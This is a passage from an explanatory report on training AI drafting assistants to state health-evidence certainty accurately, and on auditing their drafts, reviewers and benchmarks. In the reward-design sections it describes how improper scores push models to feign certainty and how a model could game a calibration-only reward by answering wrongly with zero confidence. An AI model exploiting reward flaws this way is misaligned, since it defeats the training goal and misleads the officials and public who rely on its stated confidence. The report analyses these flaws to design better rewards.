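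0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24.

Stating the accurate figure gives the better score, and no other figure would do as well. If *p* is the share of claims that are true, the expected score is always

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

and the second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

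Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *a*, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so training would push it to claim certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two published training methods that are not proper, one of which uses a version of this distance.

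The Brier score also rewards a model for telling strong claims from weak ones, which calibration error does not. If half of a model's claims come from a group that is true 90% of the time and half from a group that is true 30% of the time, the model can reach a calibration error of zero either by stating 60% for every claim or by stating 90% and 30% for the right groups. The second approach has the better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.24.

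### Why ordinary training rewards overconfidence

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that guessing is then always the better strategy, even when the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers this way. Developers want high scores, so they have a reason to train models that guess. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing is still the better strategy whenever the search finds nothing useful.

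Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the test instructions and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is higher than *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' text gives 2, which doesn't fit their formula.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right would score −1.8 on average, so "I don't know" would be better.

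*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train models to follow explicit confidence targets. In a drafting tool, a target could set how sure the model must be before it fills a gap from memory instead of marking it for the official.

Kalai and colleagues explain convincingly what the tests reward, but they do not measure how much overconfidence the tests cause. They also deal mainly with whether a model answers at all, whereas a drafting assistant more often has to choose between "may" and "will".

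Zhou and colleagues found that human preferences have a similar effect. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models, which learn from ratings and then score a language model's answers during training, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3) to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the high-confidence versions, even for answers that raters had rejected.

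One fix was to retrain the reward model to give higher scores for high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school maths problems, this cut one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge can create the opposite bias, toward hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* examines GPT-4V's ratings of a large set of answers about images. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones.

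### Rewards for accurate confidence

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a model to express confidence in longer texts. The researchers had Llama 2 7B, a small model that is now long out of date, write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model merged each topic's paragraphs into one summary, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The researchers then trained Llama on the summaries.

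They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A simulated reader read each paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so it was higher when the paragraph led the reader towards the truth and very low when it made the reader confidently wrong.

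The trained model was about as accurate as a version trained only for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated. This held with human readers on trivia questions and with simulated readers on biomedical ones. But its prose was full of phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", which avoid the problem of vague words but would look odd in a health notice. The principle of scoring a text by what a reader concludes from it is still worth keeping.

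Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a simpler reward. Their model gives an answer and a numerical confidence, and receives

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore earns 0.64 and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36, so the model gains from finding better answers as well as from stating its confidence accurately.

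The first term is essential because, with the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier part with a logarithmic score would bring the problem back even with the first term, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

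The main experiment used questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues gave the model both, one or neither of these paragraphs, along with irrelevant ones. A drafting tool is in a similar position when its document search misses something. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 of these questions and also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
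|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error on the training task, though the error stayed large, and made calibration worse on the other tasks.

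Training reduced error far more than prompting did. When the researchers told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

An error of 0.21 on other tasks is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. An agency should therefore not expect a model trained on trivia or mathematics to be well calibrated about vaccines.

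### Training methods from 2026

A health notice contains many claims, so a single confidence score for the page would not be much use. A page with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, has only a 35% chance of being entirely right, and nobody could tell from that number which claim to check. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to divide a long answer into separate claims and give a confidence for each. This raised the accuracy of claims in biographies by up to 39.9%.

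Liu and colleagues aim for faithful calibration of each sentence. In the first stage, the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence, and the reward depends mainly on how well the scores match its internal confidence. The model also predicts how good that match is. Answers with an above-average match count for more in training when this prediction is more accurate. In the second stage, another model turns the scores into ordinary hedges.

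This raised the average score across ten sets of questions, on the same kind of scale from 0 to 1, from 0.60 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 0.61 even with a prompt designed for the purpose. In at least 95% of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those from the earlier method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which tended to repeat the same phrases.

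The second stage could be useful to an agency even if the first is not. The agency could replace the list of hedges with its own defined terms and change the list later without retraining the model.

Liu and colleagues' results also show why the choice of target matters. For Llama, their method matched wording to internal confidence better than simpler reinforcement learning did (0.84 compared with 0.77, measured before the numbers were converted into words). But Llama's internal confidence was a worse guide to whether its answers were right, with a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20. For Qwen, both measures improved.

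A model can still be overconfident when it answers questions from retrieved documents. In *CalibraRL* (2026), one such model had a calibration error of 0.318 before the proposed training and gave many wrong answers with more than 80% confidence.

Training data can also unintentionally teach a model to state extreme confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets confidence targets partly by how often a model solves each question. The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The paper proposes rebalancing the examples before training.

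None of these methods tests whether a model can judge the strength of medical evidence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 downloadable models to grade the evidence behind short medical claims on a four-level scale. Their grades were no better than chance.

A simple statistical tool that used the models' internal activations did better, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But it relied largely on the wording of the claims and did not generalize to other topics or grading systems.

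The models had only the claims, not the studies behind them, and the largest were much weaker than today's best. A current model with the full studies would probably do better. Still, an assistant should use an expert grade if it has one and ask for one if it doesn't.

### A proposal for training a drafting assistant

Nobody has tested the particular combination of data and rewards proposed below. Belem and colleagues suggest penalising changes in certainty during training, but they did not try it.

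| Training data | What the model receives | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence summaries with expert ratings | Findings, who took part, and a certainty rating for each outcome | Public text with the same certainty and scope |
| Dated sequences | The old advice, the new evidence and the reason for any change | An update that states what changed and why |
| Withdrawn sources | A draft, its sources and the current status of each source | A correction that claims no more than the withdrawal shows |

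Systematic reviews that use GRADE can supply the first kind of data, because they rate each outcome separately. Developers should add pairs of summaries that are identical except for the rating. If the rating changes from high to low, the only change in the model's wording should be from "prevents" to "may prevent". Developers should also leave the rating out of some examples, as Damani and colleagues left out paragraphs, and reward the model for asking for it.

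*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) offers another useful format, with answer labels that include "No Difference", "Insufficient Data" and "Uncertain Effect". Training on these labels could help a model avoid treating an inconclusive trial, like the one on glasses, as proof that something does not work.

Tayebi Arasteh's collection is less suitable than its size suggests. Of its 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 got their grade from an automated ranking of trials by risk of bias, and 346 come from its two American expert panels. Only 513 claims have a high grade, and about three-quarters of those are false, nearly all because they describe practices that trials later overturned. A model trained on this collection could easily learn to assign low confidence to well-supported advice.

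A training example could give the model what the CDC knew about masks in February 2020, then what it knew on 3 April, and have it draft guidance for each date. The developer should score each draft against the evidence available on its date. "We don't yet know whether masks protect healthy people" would earn full marks for February, whatever later studies found. If the input doesn't explain why the guidance changed, the model should leave a marked gap where the reason would go.

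*MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to update summaries as new material arrives, suggests a way to score the sequences. A second model answers multiple-choice questions using only the summary. It gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for answering that the summary lacks the information, and −1/3 for a wrong answer. A random guess among four options therefore scores 0.25 − 0.75/3 = 0 on average. For public guidance, the questions could cover what the agency now advises, what it advised before and why the advice changed.

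To train the model to handle withdrawn sources, the developer could present the same hydroxychloroquine notice three times, once with the Lancet paper in good standing, once with it under an expression of concern, and once with it retracted. The developer should lower the reward if the model calls the data fake or the drug safe. Many of the examples should involve sound papers, or the model may learn to distrust every source.

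A simple reward for all three kinds of data would be

reward = *c* − *w* × average of (*d* − *r*)² − *v* × *u*.

Here *r* is the assessors' rating, from 1 for very low to 4 for high, and *d* is the rating that readers would infer from the draft. The average covers every claim in the draft. The term *c* is the share of required points that the draft includes, and *u* counts errors such as adding an unsupported qualification or omitting a limit on who took part. The developer chooses the weights *w* and *v*.

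The spray has a rating of 2. "The spray prevents flu" sounds like a 4, so its squared error is 4. "We don't know whether the spray prevents flu" sounds like a 1, so its squared error is 1. "The spray may prevent flu" sounds like a 2, so its squared error is 0. Squaring each difference before averaging stops an overstatement in one sentence from cancelling an understatement in another.

Without the term *c*, a model could avoid every error by leaving out the difficult claims. Developers should also avoid penalizing overstatement much more than understatement. If a model can't distinguish a low rating from a moderate one, unequal penalties will train it to choose low every time.

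Asking people to estimate *d* for every draft would be too slow, so another model would have to do most of the scoring. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for how decisive short texts sound correlated at 0.88 with people's scores. Small differences between two versions of a sentence are harder to judge, and people in Belem and colleagues' study often disagreed about them. A developer should therefore combine scores from several models and regularly compare them with real readers' scores.

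Many agencies rent a commercial model and can't retrain it. They could still have the model write several drafts, score each with the same reward, and show the official the one that scores best. Belem and colleagues suggest a similar selection method. Generating several drafts costs more per notice, and selection can't help if every draft has the same fault.

### Disputed ratings, stock caveats and late outcomes

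When assessors disagree, the reward can use all of their ratings. If three assessors rate the evidence low and two rate it moderate, "may prevent" has an average squared error of 0.4, "probably prevents" has 0.6 and "prevents" has 2.8. The first two wordings have similar errors, and the third is clearly wrong.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends calibration rewards to several possible answers at once, so a model could also learn to report the split between assessors to the official. When an agency has adopted one rating, the public draft should use it. A difference of one level between assessors doesn't justify telling the public that experts are divided.

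Stock caveats are a more serious problem, because a model might learn that "more research is needed" is always safe. If training examples are spread evenly over the four ratings, a model that always writes "may" has an average squared error of 1.5, so the reward discourages this. The paired summaries also help, since the same caveat can't be right for both ratings. Neither check would catch a vague sentence that doesn't change the apparent rating, so the developer should count any caveat as unsupported unless it matches a specific passage in the source.

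Liu and colleagues worked to vary the wording of hedges, which suits a conversation, but an agency should use the same term whenever the certainty is the same, even if the text becomes repetitive.

Developers can train a model for source fidelity without waiting for outcomes, because the evidence assessment already exists when the model writes the draft. Training for factual calibration is harder because outcomes arrive late, and older cases are poor substitutes because the model's training data may already contain the answers. Developers could use questions that trials settled after the training data ended, but there will be few of these for any one subject.

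The dated sequences of historical cases should also include plenty of advice that stayed the same. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that trials overturned. A model trained only on such cases would learn that advice usually changes, and might then warn readers on every page that the guidance may change.

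## How drafts and drafting tools can be audited

Even a well-trained drafting assistant will misstate some of the evidence. Published error rates vary widely with the model, the request and the kind of text, so an agency has to measure the rate in its own drafts. The most direct way is to check each claim against its source.

### A claim-by-claim audit

A health agency could do this every few months:

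1. Draw a random sample of the assistant's recent drafts, and mix in some that people wrote without it.
2. Split each draft into separate claims, and pair every claim with the passage in the evidence assessment that supports it. A claim with no such passage counts as unsupported.
3. Remove anything that identifies a passage as draft or source, and shuffle them all.
4. Have two people, working separately, rate how certain each passage sounds, from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).
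5. Match up the pairs again. If the draft has the higher rating, it strengthened the claim. If it has the lower one, it weakened the claim.
6. Read each assessment again for important limits that the draft left out, such as who took part in the studies.

Comparing the assistant's drafts with human drafts shows whether it does worse than the staff it helps. The texts are shuffled because a rater who expects AI to exaggerate will tend to find exaggeration. Shuffling only partly hides where a text came from, since public text usually reads more simply than an assessment. The last step catches overgeneralisation, which a certainty rating can miss.

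Here are invented results for 300 claims:

| Result | Claims | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same certainty | 258 | 86% | 82% to 89% |
| Strengthened | 15 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Weakened | 18 | 6% | 4% to 9% |
| Unsupported | 9 | 3% | 2% to 6% |

The agency should report strengthened and weakened claims separately. In an average, they would largely cancel out, hiding the fact that the assistant changed the certainty of 11% of claims.

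For a share *p* of *n* claims, the simplest 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 300, this gives 2.5% to 7.5%. The table uses Wilson's method, which is more accurate for low rates and gives 3.1% to 8.1%.

Both methods treat the 300 claims as independent, but claims from one draft share a topic, a source and a prompt. If the sample has 30 drafts with ten claims each, and errors within a draft have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 claims carry only as much information as

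300 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 158

independent ones. The interval widens to about 2.5% to 9.6%, so it is better to take a few claims from many drafts than many claims from a few.

An audit of this size can show that a tool has a serious problem, but it can't detect modest improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the agency would need about 900 claims before the change and 900 after it. Even if an audit finds no errors in 300 claims, the true rate could still be about 1%.

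### How far to trust the raters

Suppose each rater judges that the draft strengthened 20 of the 300 claims, but they agree on only 10 of them. They also agree that it did not strengthen 270 others, so they agree on 280 of 300, or 93%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each picked 20 claims at random would agree on about 88%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

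kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.933 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A third person then has to settle the 20 disputed claims. If that person upholds five, the total is 15 and the rate is 5%, but another judge could have upheld none (3.3%) or all 20 (10%). The choice of judge can therefore affect the rate more than sampling error does, and an agency that publishes only the 5% would understate its uncertainty.

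Agreement among people in Belem and colleagues' study was even lower, at about 0.25. Practice on worked examples would probably help, as would counting only differences that could change what a reader believes or does.

A language model could rate thousands of claims cheaply. GPT-5.4 mini did this reasonably well in that study, but even a good rater's mistakes can distort the total. If the model catches a share *s* of strengthened claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

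true rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If a model flags 80% of faulty claims (*s*) and 4% of sound ones (*f*), then flagging 7.8% of all claims points to a true rate of 5%, and nearly half of the flags are false alarms. To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to rate a random sample of claims, including ones the model did not flag, and repeat this when the model changes. The rating model should also differ from the drafting model, which may fail to flag the kinds of errors it tends to make.

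### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Agencies rely on staff to correct faulty drafts before publication. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, where doctors use AI to draft replies to patients.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written replies. Four replies contained errors, and at least 13 of the doctors missed each error, according to a summary from the PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 doctors missed each one. According to the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, one faulty reply gave outdated advice on the timing of COVID-19 vaccines, two others left out a serious risk, and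 the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, Medical Economics reports. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers may check less carefully as drafting assistants improve, and miss more of the errors that remain.

This was a small simulation, and doctors may miss such errors in a colleague's draft too. Several people usually read a public notice before it goes out. But if each reviewer catches 30% of errors, two reviewers working independently still miss

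0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

The second reviewer probably helps less than that in practice, because the errors that fool one reader tend to fool the next.

Thorough checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. According to the health centre C4TBH, the study's main finding is that editing an AI draft can take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch. An agency that reports large time savings should therefore check how much reviewing its staff still do. Danielle Bitterman, a researcher at Mass General Brigham, says a human in the loop is essential but not sufficient.

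An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in test drafts and counting how many they find. These should include omitted caveats, which are much harder to spot than a misspelled drug name. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not when, and someone has to make sure that no test draft reaches the public.

### A stored history of drafts and edits

If a published notice lacks a caveat, the notice alone cannot show who removed it. A stored history can:

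| Evidence assessment | Assistant's first draft | Published notice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat | No caveat | No caveat | The assistant dropped it and reviewers did not restore it |
| Caveat | Caveat | No caveat | An official cut it |
| Caveat | No caveat | Caveat | A reviewer restored it |
| No caveat | Caveat | Caveat | The assistant added it and reviewers kept it |

The agency might change the prompt or model if the first explanation is correct, but it should ask the official for a reason if the second is.

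The history needs to include the official's requests. Otherwise, if an official typed "delete the line about weak evidence", an auditor using the first row would wrongly blame the assistant. The history should also record the model's version, the documents the tool retrieved and any notes the assistant wrote, which help show whether an official knowingly cut a caveat.

### Testing the text on readers

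A notice can match its source perfectly and still mislead people. *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results* (Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues, 2022) tested the instructions for a COVID-19 home test that the FDA had authorised.

Home tests miss some infections, so the meaning of a negative result depends on how likely infection was beforehand. Suppose a test misses 30% of infections and never gives a false alarm. Of 100 people with a 50% chance of being infected, 15 will be infected and test negative, and 50 will be healthy and test negative. Someone with a negative result then still has a

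15 / (15 + 50) ≈ 23%

chance of being infected. Someone whose chance was 1% beforehand now has a chance of about 0.3%.

The researchers asked 360 American adults to imagine being Jamie, an unvaccinated 45-year-old who takes a home test. In three scenarios Jamie had symptoms, recent contact with an infected person or both, and the CDC advised quarantining even after a negative result. In the fourth, Jamie had neither and did not need to quarantine. Participants saw the authorised instructions, a redesigned version or no instructions. The analysis covered 338 participants.

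| After a negative result | Authorised text | Redesigned text | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to quarantine when they should have | 33% | 14% | 24% |
| Quarantined when they did not need to | 31% | 22% | 10% |

The redesigned text reduced the rate of the more dangerous mistake by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 31). The authorised text did worse than no instructions, but that difference and those in the second row could have been due to chance. The problem was with the result that left room for doubt, since 95% of participants chose quarantine after a positive result whichever version they saw.

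The researchers had no better evidence than the FDA had. They took the quarantine advice from the CDC's website, set out the options so that readers could compare them, and revised the text after testing it with potential users. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that in the process they found the CDC's information hard to follow, scattered across several pages and not entirely consistent.

Participants were only imagining a test result, and 64% had a college degree, so the percentages may not hold for real users. But the method is practical even in an emergency. The researchers recruited everyone in two days and paid each person $5, or $1,800 in total. About 75 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 14% and 33%. Detecting a rise from 14% to 19% would take about 860 per version.

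An agency can start with a smaller test. For Message Lab, a planned series of studies that tests public health messages on readers, Holst and colleagues tried their summaries of the glasses trial on seven people online, revised them, and then interviewed a few more people before running the full trials. A short quiz is another cheap check. In *Capillary whole-blood IgG-IgM COVID-19 self-test as a serological screening tool*, 167 people answered ten questions about a home test's instructions, and 89.2% got all ten right. They most often missed the question about non-detection of the virus.

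A test of a draft should measure what the agency wants readers to be able to do. In *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, clearer text helped people understand how accurate a self-test was but did not significantly increase their intention to isolate. In *Adequacy of Serial Self-performed SARS-CoV-2 Rapid Antigen Detection Testing*, a revised guide helped workers read their results but did not help them carry out the self-test correctly. For a notice about weak evidence, the agency should ask readers both what they would do and how sure they think the scientists are.

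### Scoring past statements

Claim audits and reader tests don't check whether the evidence assessment is correct. To find out whether the agency's confidence was justified, someone has to revisit the assessment once better evidence is available.

To audit its guidance, the agency needs a register that records each important claim's wording, stated certainty and date, and what kind of result would settle it. The agency has to specify that kind of result in advance, or people will later choose whichever study makes the agency look right. Someone who did not work on the guidance then marks each claim as true, false or still open.

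If the agency has given its terms numerical values, it can apply the Brier score. If it uses GRADE's terms, it can still check whether claims with "probably" prove true more often than claims with "may". This will take time, because a small number of claims gives an imprecise rate. If 30 of 40 "probably" claims turn out true, the rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 60% to 86%.

The reviewer should score each claim twice, once against what researchers know now and once against what they knew when the agency made it, because whether a claim turns out to be true doesn't settle whether the agency had good reason to make it. The retracted Lancet paper was right that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients, but an agency that relied on it would have been right by luck. The Surgeon General's statement that masks were "NOT effective" fails the second test, whatever later trials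 found.

Scientists run trials on disputed questions, so the settled claims in a register may make the agency look less reliable than it is across everything it publishes. The register should report how many claims are still open.

### HealthBench and its successors

An agency choosing a model will probably look at public benchmarks first. The best known for health is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message the model must answer. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty.

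*ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark of a similar kind, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 scoring criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and each conversation scores between 0 and 1, according to the news site TechRound. The score is the points earned, minus penalties, divided by the most that a reply could earn. Take an invented set of criteria for the throat spray notice:

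| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the evidence is weak | +8 |
| Says who took part in the trials | +5 |
| Explains how to get the spray | +7 |
| States that the spray prevents flu | −6 |

A draft scores (5 + 7 − 6) / 20 = 0.3 if it covers the trial participants and how to get the spray, but states that the spray prevents flu and doesn't mention that the evidence is weak. If it also said that the evidence was weak, it would score 0.7 despite contradicting itself.

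GPT-4.1 grades the answers. According to the technology site The Decoder, it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable grader, but individual grades can still be unreliable because doctors themselves disagree.

OpenAI reported that scores on the original HealthBench test rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) noted that a good average could hide weak spots, since models' worst-case performance was about a third lower. HealthBench is now less useful for choosing between models. *InclusionMed* (2026) reran eight health benchmarks to find ones that still separate models, and dropped HealthBench because the scores of eight models barely differed. It also dropped PubHealthBench, the UKHSA's test of official guidance, because at least three models scored 85 or more.

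OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 conversations with clinicians, about a third of them from doctors who were looking for weaknesses, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. By September, the leading scores were 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI built the test and ran its rivals' models itself, so an agency should give more weight to independent results.

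In *InclusionMed*, the ten best models overall all scored higher on patient communication (median 69.1) than on any other skill in HealthBench Professional. This may be promising for public guidance, but the project's five benchmarks together contain only 32 tasks of this kind, and none of the benchmarks is primarily about helping patients or the public.

In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that progress in health includes "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence". But a model could do this well in a chat and still draft official guidance poorly, and the HealthBench test could miss the problem. The models it tests usually answer from their own knowledge, so it can't show whether they would preserve the certainty of an assessment they had been given. It also has no cases where an official asks the model to remove a caveat, or where a journal has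 just withdrawn a notice's main source. And because it adds up points, a reply that drops a caveat can make up the lost points by being thorough elsewhere.

Other scores have similar gaps. Artificial Analysis's *Healthcare & Medical Index* gives 10% of its weight to avoiding invented answers and none specifically to how certain the wording sounds.

An agency could borrow the method and write its own cases. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* is free software that runs the test on any model, and an agency's programmers could adapt it. The agency would learn more from fifty cases with real assessments, awkward requests and withdrawn sources than from a national ranking of models. Some criteria should be compulsory, so that a draft fails if it drops a caveat that matters for safety. *ClinConsensus* has a similar rule, giving no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 of their 30 criteria.

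### When the agency wants the misleading wording

All these checks depend on the agency wanting accurate drafts. If its leaders want a misleading claim, they can have the evidence assessment rewritten to match, and the draft will then pass a claim-by-claim audit. They can also exempt the page from the audit or have someone write it without the assistant.

The auditor therefore has to be a body whose staff and budget the agency does not control, such as a legislature's audit office or a panel appointed by scientific societies. It should choose the pages itself, include text that people wrote without AI, and compare claims with independent reviews as well as the agency's own assessment. The auditor would find the false doubt on the CDC's autism page only by checking it against the independent reviews. The agency should be able to reply to the findings but not block them.

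Independent auditors can also be biased. The societies may have defended the old advice for years, and a legislature can be as partisan as a health secretary. Auditors should therefore publish their claim pairs so that critics can rate the pairs again.

Existing oversight does not audit how drafts convey uncertainty. The British government's April 2025 assessment of Assist, *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)*, rated the tool green on all 14 points of the standard for digital services. It did not check the drafts, though it included optional advice to consider a long-term content designer who could assess their quality. Courts can expose bad sources, as in the 2026 case over HHS grants, but only after somebody sues. In a 2026 commentary, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that public health bodies are adopting AI tools without adequate vetting, according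 to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*.

Universities and journalists can already compare a published page's claims with the scientific reviews without permission. But they can't tell whether a model or an official removed a caveat without the draft history, so the agency should have to keep that history even if it doesn't publish it.

At a minimum, the agency should publish:

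- how the auditors chose and rated the claims
- the number strengthened, weakened and unsupported, with intervals and the raters' agreement
- the errors that reached the public, with their corrections
- the model, its version and its standing instructions

Britain's transparency record already names the model behind Assist, and an error rate could go beside it.

The auditor can read the full draft histories in private, but publishing every draft would be a mistake. Officials who expect to see their half-formed worries in a newspaper will stop writing them down, which would make the record less useful to everyone. However, if the assistant warned in a note that a claim went beyond the evidence and an official published the claim anyway, the public should see the note and the official's reason for overruling it.
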